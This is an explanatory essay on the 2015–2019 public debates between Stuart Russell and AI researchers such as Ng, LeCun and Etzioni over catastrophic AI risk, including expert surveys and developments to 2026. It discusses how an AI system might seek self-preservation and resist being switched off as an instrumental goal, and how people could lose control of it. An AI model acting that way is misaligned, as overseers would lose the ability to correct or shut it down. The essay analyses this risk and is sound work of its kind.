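# Stuart Russell and the AI Researchers Who Dismissed Catastrophic Risk: The Public Debates of 2015 to 2019

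## The two sides and the exchanges of 2015 to 2019

Between 2015 and 2019, a handful of prominent researchers argued in public over whether artificial intelligence built by the usual methods could one day escape human control and cause a catastrophe, and whether work on that risk should start now or could wait. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it could happen and that the work should start at once. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought the danger was remote, or that the people who feared it were confused about what intelligence is. They argued in interviews, conference panels and magazine articles, and in the autumn of 2019 in a long comment thread on Facebook.

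Most of the early alarm came from outside the field. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might follow if people built machines far more capable than themselves, and Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates then gave similar warnings. Conitzer (2016), in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, explained why his fellow AI researchers were slow to join in. The field had been through "AI winters", when early promises failed, funding shrank and its reputation suffered. Researchers had learned to avoid claims that looked like hype or could not be tested by experiment, and talk of machines taking over seemed to have both faults.

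### Russell's position

AI researchers could not regard Russell as an outsider. He wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig, and he founded and directed Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence.

Russell criticised what he called the standard model of AI, in which people choose an objective (the quantity a machine is to maximise), take it as correct, and build a machine that pursues it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he argued that people cannot state an objective completely and correctly, or foresee the harm a highly capable machine would do in pursuing a wrong one. He proposed to replace the standard model with what he called provably beneficial AI, whose three principles he had set out for general readers in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016),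 a Scientific American article. Under these principles, the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, or preferences; it starts out uncertain what those preferences are; and it learns about them by observing the choices people make, a technique researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Russell held that such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, a claim his group worked out in a model known as the off-switch game.

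The word "provably" in the title of Russell's lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, expressed an ambition. The slides described the theorem he wanted, which would state a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it as well as you like, and show that the human is better off with the robot than without it. Russell also rejected two views that critics often attributed to people like him. He called the Hollywood idea of machines that spontaneously turn evil "just silly", and he wrote in 2016 that there were probably decades left to plan.

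### Four terms, with a cleaning robot

Much of the dispute depended on a few technical terms, and one small example illustrates most of them. Suppose a robot earns one point each time it cleans a room, and its objective is to maximise those points. Its battery is either full or low. Cleaning on a full battery leaves the battery low. Cleaning on a low battery also earns a point, but half the time the robot then runs flat and never moves again. It can instead recharge, which earns nothing and fills the battery.

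That is a complete Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of making choices step by step. It has states (full, low, flat), actions (clean, recharge), probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. Solving an MDP means finding the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward on average. If this robot starts with a full battery and never recharges, it collects an average of three points before it stops for good. It gets one point for the first room and an average of two more after that (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If it recharges whenever the battery is low, it collects fifty points in a hundred steps.

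The robot gets no points for recharging, but any good long-run plan includes it. Recharging is an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Russell's best-known example, a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is "dead", applies the same reasoning to the off switch.

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, would not qualify because it could only play Go. A machine that outdid the best people at Go, physics and negotiation would be getting close.

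### The sceptics, and two people in between

LeCun directed AI research at Facebook in the first years of the debate, and by 2019 he was the company's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University. Ng had led the Google Brain team, taught at Stanford and founded the online-course company Coursera. When he entered the debate, he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu (Garling, 2015, *Google Brain’s Co-inventor Tells Why He’s Building Chinese Neural Networks*). Both were leaders in deep learning, which trains large networks of simple connected units on data and was behind most of AI's recent successes. Etzioni and Zador were not leaders in that field. Etzioni was an AI researcher who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Zador was a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and he based his case on evolution and animal behaviour.

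The four did not share one argument, so an answer to one of them may not answer the others. Ng's complaint was mainly about time. He saw no realistic path from the software of 2015 to anything dangerous, and compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni wanted data. He had also attributed the fear of intelligent machines to a "Frankenstein complex", a remark that appears in The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). LeCun and Zador (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, denied that intelligence brings any drive to dominate. They argued that evolution gave animals a survival instinct and that no such process had shaped machines.

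Russell's opponents all thought AI could cause harm. Ng expected machines to displace workers faster than industrialisation had. LeCun and Zador listed weapons, economic disruption and failures in systems that lives depend on as dangers. They disagreed with Russell about one danger, that people might accidentally lose control of a machine.

Two other researchers took positions between the two sides. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal was, like LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. When Popular Science interviewed them in 2015, both regarded the hand-wringing over AI as largely irrelevant and bad for the field. By 2019 Bengio was pressing LeCun to answer Russell. He still disliked the Terminator imagery and thought the machines that worried Russell were "not for tomorrow", but he now said it was not too early to start thinking about the problem, and he liked Russell's idea of machines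 that are uncertain about their objective. Francesca Rossi had been a professor at the University of Padua and president of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence when she joined a Wall Street Journal panel, *Does Artificial Intelligence Pose a Threat?* (2015). She agreed with Russell that value alignment (making a machine's objective match what people actually want) was an unsolved research problem. She was more hopeful than he was about solving it, and like LeCun she asked why anyone would build a powerful machine without it.

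### The exchanges

| Date | What happened | Direct exchange? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Ng made the Mars comparison in an interview with the news site Fusion | No. Russell answered later, in slides and in print |
| 30 June 2015 | Russell spoke on a panel at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a policy institute | Yes, but with none of the four sceptics |
| 12–17 February 2016 | Bostrom spoke at the conference of the main American AI association (AAAI) in Phoenix; Etzioni commented on a panel afterwards | Etzioni responded to Bostrom, not to Russell |
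| June 2016 | Russell's article appeared in Scientific American | No. He replied to researchers he did not name |
| 20 September 2016 | Etzioni published a poll of AI researchers in MIT Technology Review | Led to the next entry |
| By 2 November 2016 | Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine, and Etzioni responded | Yes, in print |
| March 2017 | Vanity Fair carried Russell's criticism of LeCun | No. LeCun's reply in the Facebook thread came in 2019 |
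| 26 September 2019 | LeCun and Zador's essay appeared on Scientific American's website | No. Russell answered on Facebook |
| Between 26 September and 10 October 2019 | LeCun, Zador, Russell, Bengio, Rossi and others argued on Facebook | Yes |
| October 2019 | Russell published *Human Compatible* | No. He answered earlier statements by the sceptics |
| Autumn 2019 | The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied to the book | In print |

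In these exchanges, Russell directly engaged members of the sceptical group only twice, first Etzioni in 2016 and then LeCun and Zador in 2019. He and Ng never engaged each other directly. Ng's interview survives in full as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, and the robotics site Robohub linked to the original on 27 February 2015. Ng used the comparison again at a technology conference the following March, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. Russell's printed reply came in October 2019, more than four years after the interview.

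The discussion on the ITIF panel was mild. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, listed the speakers: Russell; Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI; the AI researchers Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin; and Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president. According to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), their guesses about when machines might reach superhuman intelligence ranged from 5 to 150 years, but they broadly agreed that researchers should work on making machines perform as designed. Atkinson worried that "doomsday scenarios" could cut off research funding or provoke a backlash.

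The disagreement was more heated in Phoenix the next February. After Bostrom's talk, Conitzer saw researchers complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. On the panel, Etzioni got supportive laughs when he pointed out that the talk contained no data, though he immediately granted that this was inherent to the subject. Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, doubted that machines would design ever smarter machines in a runaway "intelligence explosion", and asked what experiment could test the idea.

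A month later Etzioni sought data of his own. The AAAI sent its fellows a single question on his behalf, about when superintelligence would arrive, and that September he published the answers under a headline saying that experts did not see a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that a question about dates could not show what anyone thought about danger. Russell, who had filled in the poll, complained that Etzioni had misconstrued his answer. Etzioni's response of 2 November was conciliatory in tone. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, repeated that scientists should judge the risk on data, and left the remaining differences for time to settle.

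The quarrel with LeCun took longer to escalate. LeCun had told the BBC that robots would not turn on people because nobody would build human drives such as hunger or self-preservation into them. Russell, speaking to Maureen Dowd for a Vanity Fair article about Elon Musk, called LeCun's view of self-preservation "simply and mathematically false", and added that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms". Fortune (2017) recommended Dowd's article to its readers on 27 March 2017. Two and a half years later, LeCun wrote on Facebook that Russell had called him stupid. The passage he quoted does not contain the word, but it could easily be read as an insult.

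That Facebook thread is the fullest record of the two sides answering each other. Ben Pace transcribed it as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, improving the formatting and fixing some typos. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* brought it to a wider audience on 10 October 2019. The thread began when LeCun posted a link to the new essay. A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that power and survival would help with almost any goal, so a machine could seek them without any instinct for them, and that LeCun had never addressed this. Russell restated the objection as a Markov decision process (MDP). Bengio asked LeCun for his response, and LeCun gave five numbered reasons for not worrying, most of them about safeguards that any competent designer would include.

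These were informal comments on a social network, and at one point LeCun had to ask whether Russell was answering him or Zador. But the thread narrowed the disagreement. LeCun ended by listing what he thought everyone accepted: nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective, and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought the remaining dispute was over how likely people were to accidentally build a machine that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and somehow impossible to correct. Bengio suspected that part of the difference was how much risk each side would accept. He wrote that LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the alignment problem, and that Russell was not.

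*Human Compatible* came out that October with a chapter on the controversy, "The Not-So-Great Debate". Russell closed the chapter with a joke that Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* reproduces. In the joke, sceptics and believers both think that nobody should panic or ban AI research, and that a couple of bright people should start working on the problem. This understates Russell's own position, since he was asking the whole field to give up the standard model. In her reply that autumn, Mitchell challenged a different assumption, that a machine could be superintelligent and still misunderstand what people had asked it to do.

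## Is advanced AI too far off to worry about?

Ng's comparison of killer robots with overpopulation on Mars is probably the most repeated line of the debate, and people usually quote it without the rest of the interview. In Splinter's text, he first said he saw no "realistic path" from the systems he and others were shipping to anything that would "turn evil", and that most of the people he talked to did not think the field was on its way to sentience or consciousness. When the reporter asked him to imagine forty more years of progress, Ng gave no date but said human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". His evidence was machine translation. The systems of 2015 had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in existence, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction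 of it, so people must learn in some other way.

Ng said he did not work on the problem of evil AI "for the same reason that I don't work on combating overpopulation" on Mars. A crowded, polluted Mars might be an emergency in some future century, he argued, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. He did not know when evil AI might arrive, but said it could be hundreds or thousands of years away.

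That answer contains three claims, and a person could accept any one of them without the others:

- Distance: dangerous AI is centuries away.
- Path: nobody knows how to get from present software to such a machine.
- Work: even someone who takes the danger seriously has nothing useful to do about it yet.

Some readers noticed the difference at the time. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), one commenter thought Ng's remark about not knowing how to work on the problem productively was accurate, even for someone who had looked into it. Another explained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claimed only that nobody could be confident of having enough time, not that dangerous AI was close. At the 2016 conference that Higginbotham covered, Ng said he had no objection to committees on the subject, as long as he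 did not have to sit on one.

In the Facebook thread of 2019, LeCun based his argument on the lack of a known path to advanced AI, not on a timescale of centuries. He wrote that the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous machine of non-trivial intelligence. He argued that engineers trained the AI systems of 2019 in advance to optimise an objective, and that the finished systems did their tasks without referring to it again, so they could not devise new ways of pursuing it. Programs that did invent strategies existed in games and simple simulations, he said, but they learned much too inefficiently to be practical in the real world.

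Russell answered that if a future machine had the wrong objective, pursuing it more successfully would be a problem, and that people can see this without knowing how the machine would do it. He was criticising a general plan, and people can find a flaw in a plan before they build anything from it. But LeCun had a point about engineering, because engineers can't test a repair without something to test it on.

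### An asteroid, a trip to Mars, and Rutherford

Russell replied to Ng in print in his October 2019 article. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a defence, because nobody can say in advance how long one will take to develop. So the right time to start depends on how long preparation will take as well as on the date of the danger.

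The principle is sound, and it shows that a problem's distance is not by itself a reason to delay work on it. But the example makes Russell's case look stronger than it was. His astronomers know that the collision is coming, when it will happen, and the physics of pushing an asteroid off course. AI researchers in 2019 knew nothing comparable. They were more like people who suspect that large asteroids exist but have not seen one. Such people should still do something, but the sensible step is to survey the sky, which costs much less than a worldwide emergency project.

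In his second reply, Russell revised Ng's Mars analogy. Ng's audience finds overpopulation on Mars funny partly because nobody is moving billions of people there. Russell pointed out that people are spending enormous scientific and technical resources on making AI more capable. He wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what anyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

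Russell's version corrects a fault in Ng's analogy. Overpopulation builds up over generations, so the people living through it can see it coming and respond, whereas a lack of air would kill the first arrivals. If loss of control of an AI system would be sudden, Ng chose the wrong kind of problem. But Russell's version is also weak, because no one could organise such an expedition and forget the air. The rocket engineers would have to solve that problem to get anybody there alive. LeCun and Rossi said much the same about safeguards in AI, and the analogy can't be used to judge whether they were right, because Russell simply assumed that the planners would be negligent.

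Russell (2014) had used his historical example before Ng's remark, in *Of myths and moonshine*, a short essay for the website Edge.org that replied to several sceptics. One of them, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had suggested that advanced AI was centuries away. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed the hope of getting power from the transmutation of atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction set off by neutrons. Russell concluded that sometimes only hours pass between an expert saying something is impossible and someone having the idea that makes it possible.

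The story greatly weakens one of Ng's claims. If Szilard could find the path the day after Rutherford saw none, then Ng's seeing no path in 2015 was weak evidence about 2025. The story weakens Ng's other claims less.

Russell picked a case in which the doubter was wrong, but one case doesn't show how often confident doubters are wrong. In 1989 most physicists doubted that anyone had produced cold fusion, and they were right. AI researchers have also repeatedly promised intelligent machines far too early, which led to the periods of reduced funding and interest known as AI winters.

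Szilard's idea was also a long way from a machine. In 1933 he did not know of any element that would sustain the reaction. He demonstrated the key step in uranium in March 1939, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. The gap between idea and working device was short, but it was nine years, not hours. Not all experts in 1933 agreed with Rutherford, either. UnHerd points out that the chemist Frederick Soddy thought atomic power was possible, so an educated outsider who saw two eminent scientists contradicting each other could reasonably have concluded that the question was open. Russell claimed little more than that. He wrote that the story proved nothing about AI ending the world, and that a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal chance was enough.

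### The timing argument in numbers

It helps to put figures on the asteroid principle. The ones below are invented for illustration.

If making advanced AI safe will take 20 years of work, and there is a 10% chance of such AI arriving within 20 years, then work that starts today has a 10% chance of finishing too late. Waiting increases that chance. If the yearly odds of arrival stay at about half a percent, work that starts in 10 years has about a 15% chance of finishing too late, since that is the chance of the AI arriving within 30 years. For work that starts in 20 years, the chance is 19%.

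So a person can think advanced AI is probably a long way off and still have good reason to start preparing now, as in the example, where the machine has a 90% chance of being more than 20 years away. To defend waiting on grounds of distance alone, Ng would have needed to put the chance of early arrival close to zero, or to expect at least as much warning as preparation would take. "Hundreds of years, maybe thousands, I don't know" is a rough guess, which makes a near-zero probability hard to justify.

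Ng's better defence was his claim that nobody can do useful work on the risk before the design of the machine is known. The calculation assumes that a year of effort in 2015 is worth as much as a year of effort later. If Ng was right, starting early would not reduce the risk, and the argument for urgency would fail regardless of when advanced AI arrives.

But the danger is no smaller if early work is useless, a point Ng did not discuss. Suppose useful work can start only when the design appears, five years before the finished machine, and the work takes 20 years. It would then be at least 15 years late, whether people began worrying in 2015 or in 2050. Avoiding the danger would depend on the late work being quick, or on people being willing to hold the machine back until they have finished. Ng's example obscures this because people on an overcrowded planet would have plenty of time to react.

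Early work is presumably worth something, but less than later work, so whether to fund it depends a good deal on what it costs. Funding a few dozen researchers costs little, and it can be a good investment even if most of their work comes to nothing. It would take much stronger evidence to justify redirecting a whole field, which is what Russell wanted.

### Did the early safety work turn out to be useful?

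The history of the first nuclear reactor is mixed evidence on this question. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a book about AI risk, describes how much Enrico Fermi's team knew before they ran the reactor. They knew that a splitting atom releases some neutrons at once and others after a delay, and that the delayed neutrons keep the reaction slow enough to control, up to a limit. Fermi raised the multiplication factor, the number of neutrons in each generation compared with the one before, to 100.06%. Radioactivity then doubled every two minutes, as he had predicted. If the factor had been about 0.65% higher, the reaction would no longer have depended on the delayed neutrons and would have grown too fast to control. Fermi stayed well below that level and shut the reactor down after 28 minutes, when radioactivity had increased 16,000-fold.

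Fermi's team did this safety work in advance, and it was plainly worth doing, but by then physicists had discovered fission and could measure what uranium does. On 10 September 1933 nobody could have calculated the safe limit of a reactor, because nobody had thought of one yet. On that reading, Ng was right about any period before the basic mechanism is known, and the question is whether 2015 was such a period for AI.

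Events suggest that advanced AI was not, or not entirely, too far off to worry about. The best test case is a method for learning what people want from the choices they make. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, written with long-run safety in mind. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip looked closer to the desired behaviour. A second program learned to predict the answers, and the researchers used its predictions as the robot's reward. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time, the robot could do a backflip, a trick that is hard to specify in a hand-written reward.

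OpenAI later applied the method to language models, using written answers instead of the video clips. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way, and the technique became a standard part of how companies build AI systems. People worried about advanced AI had therefore found something productive to do within about two years of Ng's interview.

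That is good evidence against Ng's claim about work, with some limits. Christiano's group experimented on simulated robots and Atari games that existed in 2017. They did not need a theory of superintelligence, and their success supports practical work on current systems more than Russell's hope of proving theorems about future ones. Companies selling chatbots also had commercial reasons to want obedient models, and would probably have found a similar method eventually. The most important limit is that the method relies on people being able to tell which result is better. Anyone can judge a backflip, but a long proof or a million lines of code is much harder to judge, so the method's usefulness today does not show that it would control a machine much more capable than the people rating it.

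### "Probably even possible"

One group of researchers went further than Ng and questioned whether superhuman robots could exist. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that periodically asks a panel of researchers to assess the field. The summary of its first report, AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), contrasted real AI with the frightening kind in films and novels, and said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The panel included Etzioni and Brooks.

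In a scathing response, Russell wrote that this was, to his knowledge, the first time serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible, and that they were doing so amid very rapid progress. He compared them to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He found no argument or evidence for the claim in the report, and asked what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He attributed the claim to tribalism, saying that researchers had united in AI's defense because they felt outsiders were attacking it.

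Russell was right that the claim needed an argument, and the summary does not give one. But he also read the claim in the least charitable way. He turned the panel's "probably" into "impossible", and he took its remark about a "race" of robots, in a passage about films, to mean any AI at or above human level. The report was about life in a typical North American city up to 2030, so this was a passing remark in an introduction rather than a considered position on what is physically possible.

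At least one member of the panel, Etzioni, does not seem to have believed the strong version. He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of fifty or a hundred years or more. It is hard to see why that would be reasonable if malevolent AI were probably impossible. His real objection was to treating the risk as urgent, so his position was much closer to Ng's.

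### How the distance claims fared

Etzioni deserves credit for proposing a test. He thought that success at narrow tasks such as Go was little evidence of general ability. His institute therefore offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of New York State's eighth-grade science exam, which students take at about fourteen. According to Carmichael, no team scored above 60%. Etzioni took this as a sign that AI was far from reasoning across a broad range of subjects.

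That was a fair description of AI in 2016, but a poor guide to how long the gap would last. In September 2019, the month of LeCun and Zador's essay, the Allen Institute announced that its system Aristo had scored more than 90% on the exam's multiple-choice questions, excluding those with diagrams. It had also scored more than 83% on the same kind of questions from the twelfth-grade exam. Aristo was still a specialised program for science questions, so Etzioni could say that general intelligence remained distant. But much of the improvement came from language models, which had learned from large amounts of ordinary text and could be adapted to many other tasks.

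Seven years later, the comparison with schoolchildren is no longer much use. To measure progress, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. The length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

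Progress in mathematics has been even faster. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Three years earlier, as Mukunda noted in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), the company was describing its models as good at grade-school mathematics. In November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, described the hypothesis as widely considered the hardest unsolved problem in mathematics.

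This exposes a flaw in the argument that advanced AI was too far off to worry about, though it doesn't show that the machines are dangerous. Ng was right that machines needed far more text than people to learn a language, as they still do, and that the field needed new ideas. Google researchers introduced one of the most important, the transformer, in 2017, two years after his interview, and nearly all language models now use this network design. Ng's mistake was to conclude that because new ideas were needed, advanced AI was "hundreds of years" away. LeCun's 2019 complaint was also partly right. Most of today's systems are still trained in advance, as he described, yet they can plan and carry out a day's work on a computer. He wrote that nobody had a hint of a design, but the transformer was already two years old.

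Some serious people, including Mukunda, still think advanced AI is far off. He reported the leap in mathematics to warn against extrapolating from it, since learning more gets harder the more one knows. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the latest AI100 report holds that scaling, which means improving models by making them larger and giving them more data and computing power, is also running into limits. METR's figures, published ten days later, show no sign of a slowdown, but they mostly cover software tasks, and the figure of 27 hours comes from tasks with answers that someone can check.

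That qualification is important to the most careful of the dissenters. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results can be checked automatically, such as proofs, and open-ended tasks, whose results can't. They also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how slowly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. If they are right, AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are a misleading guide to when it will be able to run a company or a government department. They still want institutional reform now, and they call society's ability to withstand AI-related harm the most neglected protection against it.

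LeCun, who has since left Meta, is still sceptical, though he now expects human-level AI sooner than he once did. Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026) reported that he complained of "overblown expectations" at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and said that human-level AI was years away. In November of that year, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving soon and that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of machines a thousand times more capable than themselves.

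Ng has said more than the others about his current views. In November 2025 he told NBC News that AI was both "amazing" and "highly limited" (*An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited' and won't replace humans*). In a January 2026 issue of his newsletter, The Batch (*New Year Special! Hopes for 2026*), he complained that companies were promising artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, by quietly lowering the standard for it. He proposed a stricter test. A judge would give a computer or a skilled professional several days of remote work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The judge would not reveal the tasks beforehand, so companies could not tune their systems to them.

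It is a sensible test, and METR's results do not settle whether any system would pass it. Twenty-seven hours is about three working days, which is about the right length, but a model that succeeds only half the time is not reliable enough for a job in a call centre. Ng was less convincing about the near future. In the same letter, he worried that some chief executives were planning for AI to improve more within a year or two than was at all likely. That October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored a range of forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that nearly all of them had underestimated progress. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much.

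In February 2026 Ng said AGI was decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. That is much sooner than the hundreds or thousands of years he suggested in 2015, although he was then answering a question about AI that turns evil, which is not quite the same event. Russell's imaginary asteroid was fifty years away. If AGI is decades away, it falls within the period for which Russell said people should already be preparing, and the comparison with Mars no longer works.

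Ng has another argument, and he now relies on it more. In September 2026 he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science" and accused the industry of stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, recalled that Ng had told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. For a population of eight billion, that is an expected 800 deaths in a hundred years, which would justify very little effort to prevent. Even if AGI arrived next year, Ng would see no reason for alarm, because he does not think it would be a threat.

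## What Etzioni's poll and other expert surveys show

Ng's figure of one in 10 million is one person's estimate. Oren Etzioni was the sceptic who tried to find out how many of Ng's colleagues would agree. He did so a month after the AAAI conference of February 2016, where he had joked about the lack of data in Nick Bostrom's talk. Conitzer recalls that the official subject of Etzioni's panel was unemployment, and that the computer scientist Moshe Vardi had just compared the talk to greeting the discovery of DNA's structure with a list of ways to abuse it. Conitzer liked the comparison but thought it suggested both that some current fears would prove unfounded and that some real dangers had not yet occurred to anyone.

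### Eighty answers to one question

In March, on Etzioni's behalf, the AAAI wrote to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for important work, usually over ten years or more. The anonymous survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts, 80 fellows replied, or 41%. In head counts, they answered:

- within 10 years: nobody
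- in 10 to 25 years: 6 people (7.5%)
- in more than 25 years: 54 people (67.5%)
- never: 20 people (25%)

Etzioni combined the last two groups to get 92.5%. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few of the people who really knew the subject believed AI was a threat to humanity.

The numbers support that conclusion only if we assume that experts who think superintelligence is more than 25 years off do not regard it as a threat, and Etzioni had not asked about that. His answer options were also too coarse, since a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to choose the same answer as one who expected it in 2600. Etzioni told Carmichael that many would have chosen "several centuries from now" if he had offered it, which may well be true. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes one fellow who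 wrote, "Centuries most likely. But not never." However, one comment cannot show when the other 53 people who chose that answer expected superintelligence.

### The reply, and a check on its figures

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell pointed out that Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years". By Etzioni's reasoning, Russell was among the experts who saw no threat, and so was Bostrom, who had written that the researchers in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore climate change if its worst effects were more than 25 years away. They joked that Etzioni could just as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", which would have been about as misleading as his own.

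All of this is fair, but their use of Bostrom's survey needs more care. They wrote that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked the right people about danger. He had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey sent to 549 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013. Of these, 170 replied, including 29 of the 100 in the most-cited group. "More than half" of the respondents in that group could therefore mean 15 people. For the question about impact, the paper reports only averages, which in this group were 13% for "on balance bad" and 8% for "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Their total of 21% doesn't show what more than half the group thought. Six people who were certain of a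 bad outcome and 23 who saw no chance of one would produce almost the same figure.

Dafoe and Russell may still have counted correctly. Müller and Bostrom put the anonymous answers online, and the Future of Humanity Institute mentioned in a notice that a longer comparison of the two surveys accompanied the reply. But the magazine's readers could not have known that the claim rested on 29 people, far fewer than answered Etzioni's poll. Dafoe and Russell also did not mention in the reply that Dafoe was a research associate at the institute, which Bostrom directed.

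They did choose the right group. Respondents across all four groups put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31% on average, but people who attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence raised that average. Bostrom and Müller had organised one of the conferences and hosted the other. The attendees' average estimate for catastrophe was 24%, three times the figure from the most-cited researchers.

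Dafoe and Russell were also right that the two surveys agree about dates. The typical most-cited researcher saw an even chance that a machine could do most human jobs by 2050, and only an even chance that machines far better than people would follow within another 30 years. Anyone with those views would have chosen the third option in Etzioni's poll.

In his response, Etzioni also agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said Bostrom had accepted his apology for the Donald Trump remark. He still called his poll "unique data" on the subject, but did not answer the objection that it contained no question about risk.

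### Surveys that asked about the danger

By then, Dafoe had already helped run a survey that included the missing question. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The survey covered when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and respondents were asked for probabilities instead of a single date. The average forecast gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45.

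This exposes another weakness in Etzioni's poll. A person with exactly those views would have ticked "more than 25 years", and Etzioni would have counted them as not foreseeing such machines, even though they believed there was a one-in-ten chance of such machines by 2025.

The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" and a 20% chance of an extremely good one. Grace's group also described the argument from Russell's 2014 Edge essay, and 70% of respondents said it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. But 63% thought the problem was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable. In 2016, most of these researchers agreed with Russell that the problem was real but were closer to Ng on whether to start work on it.

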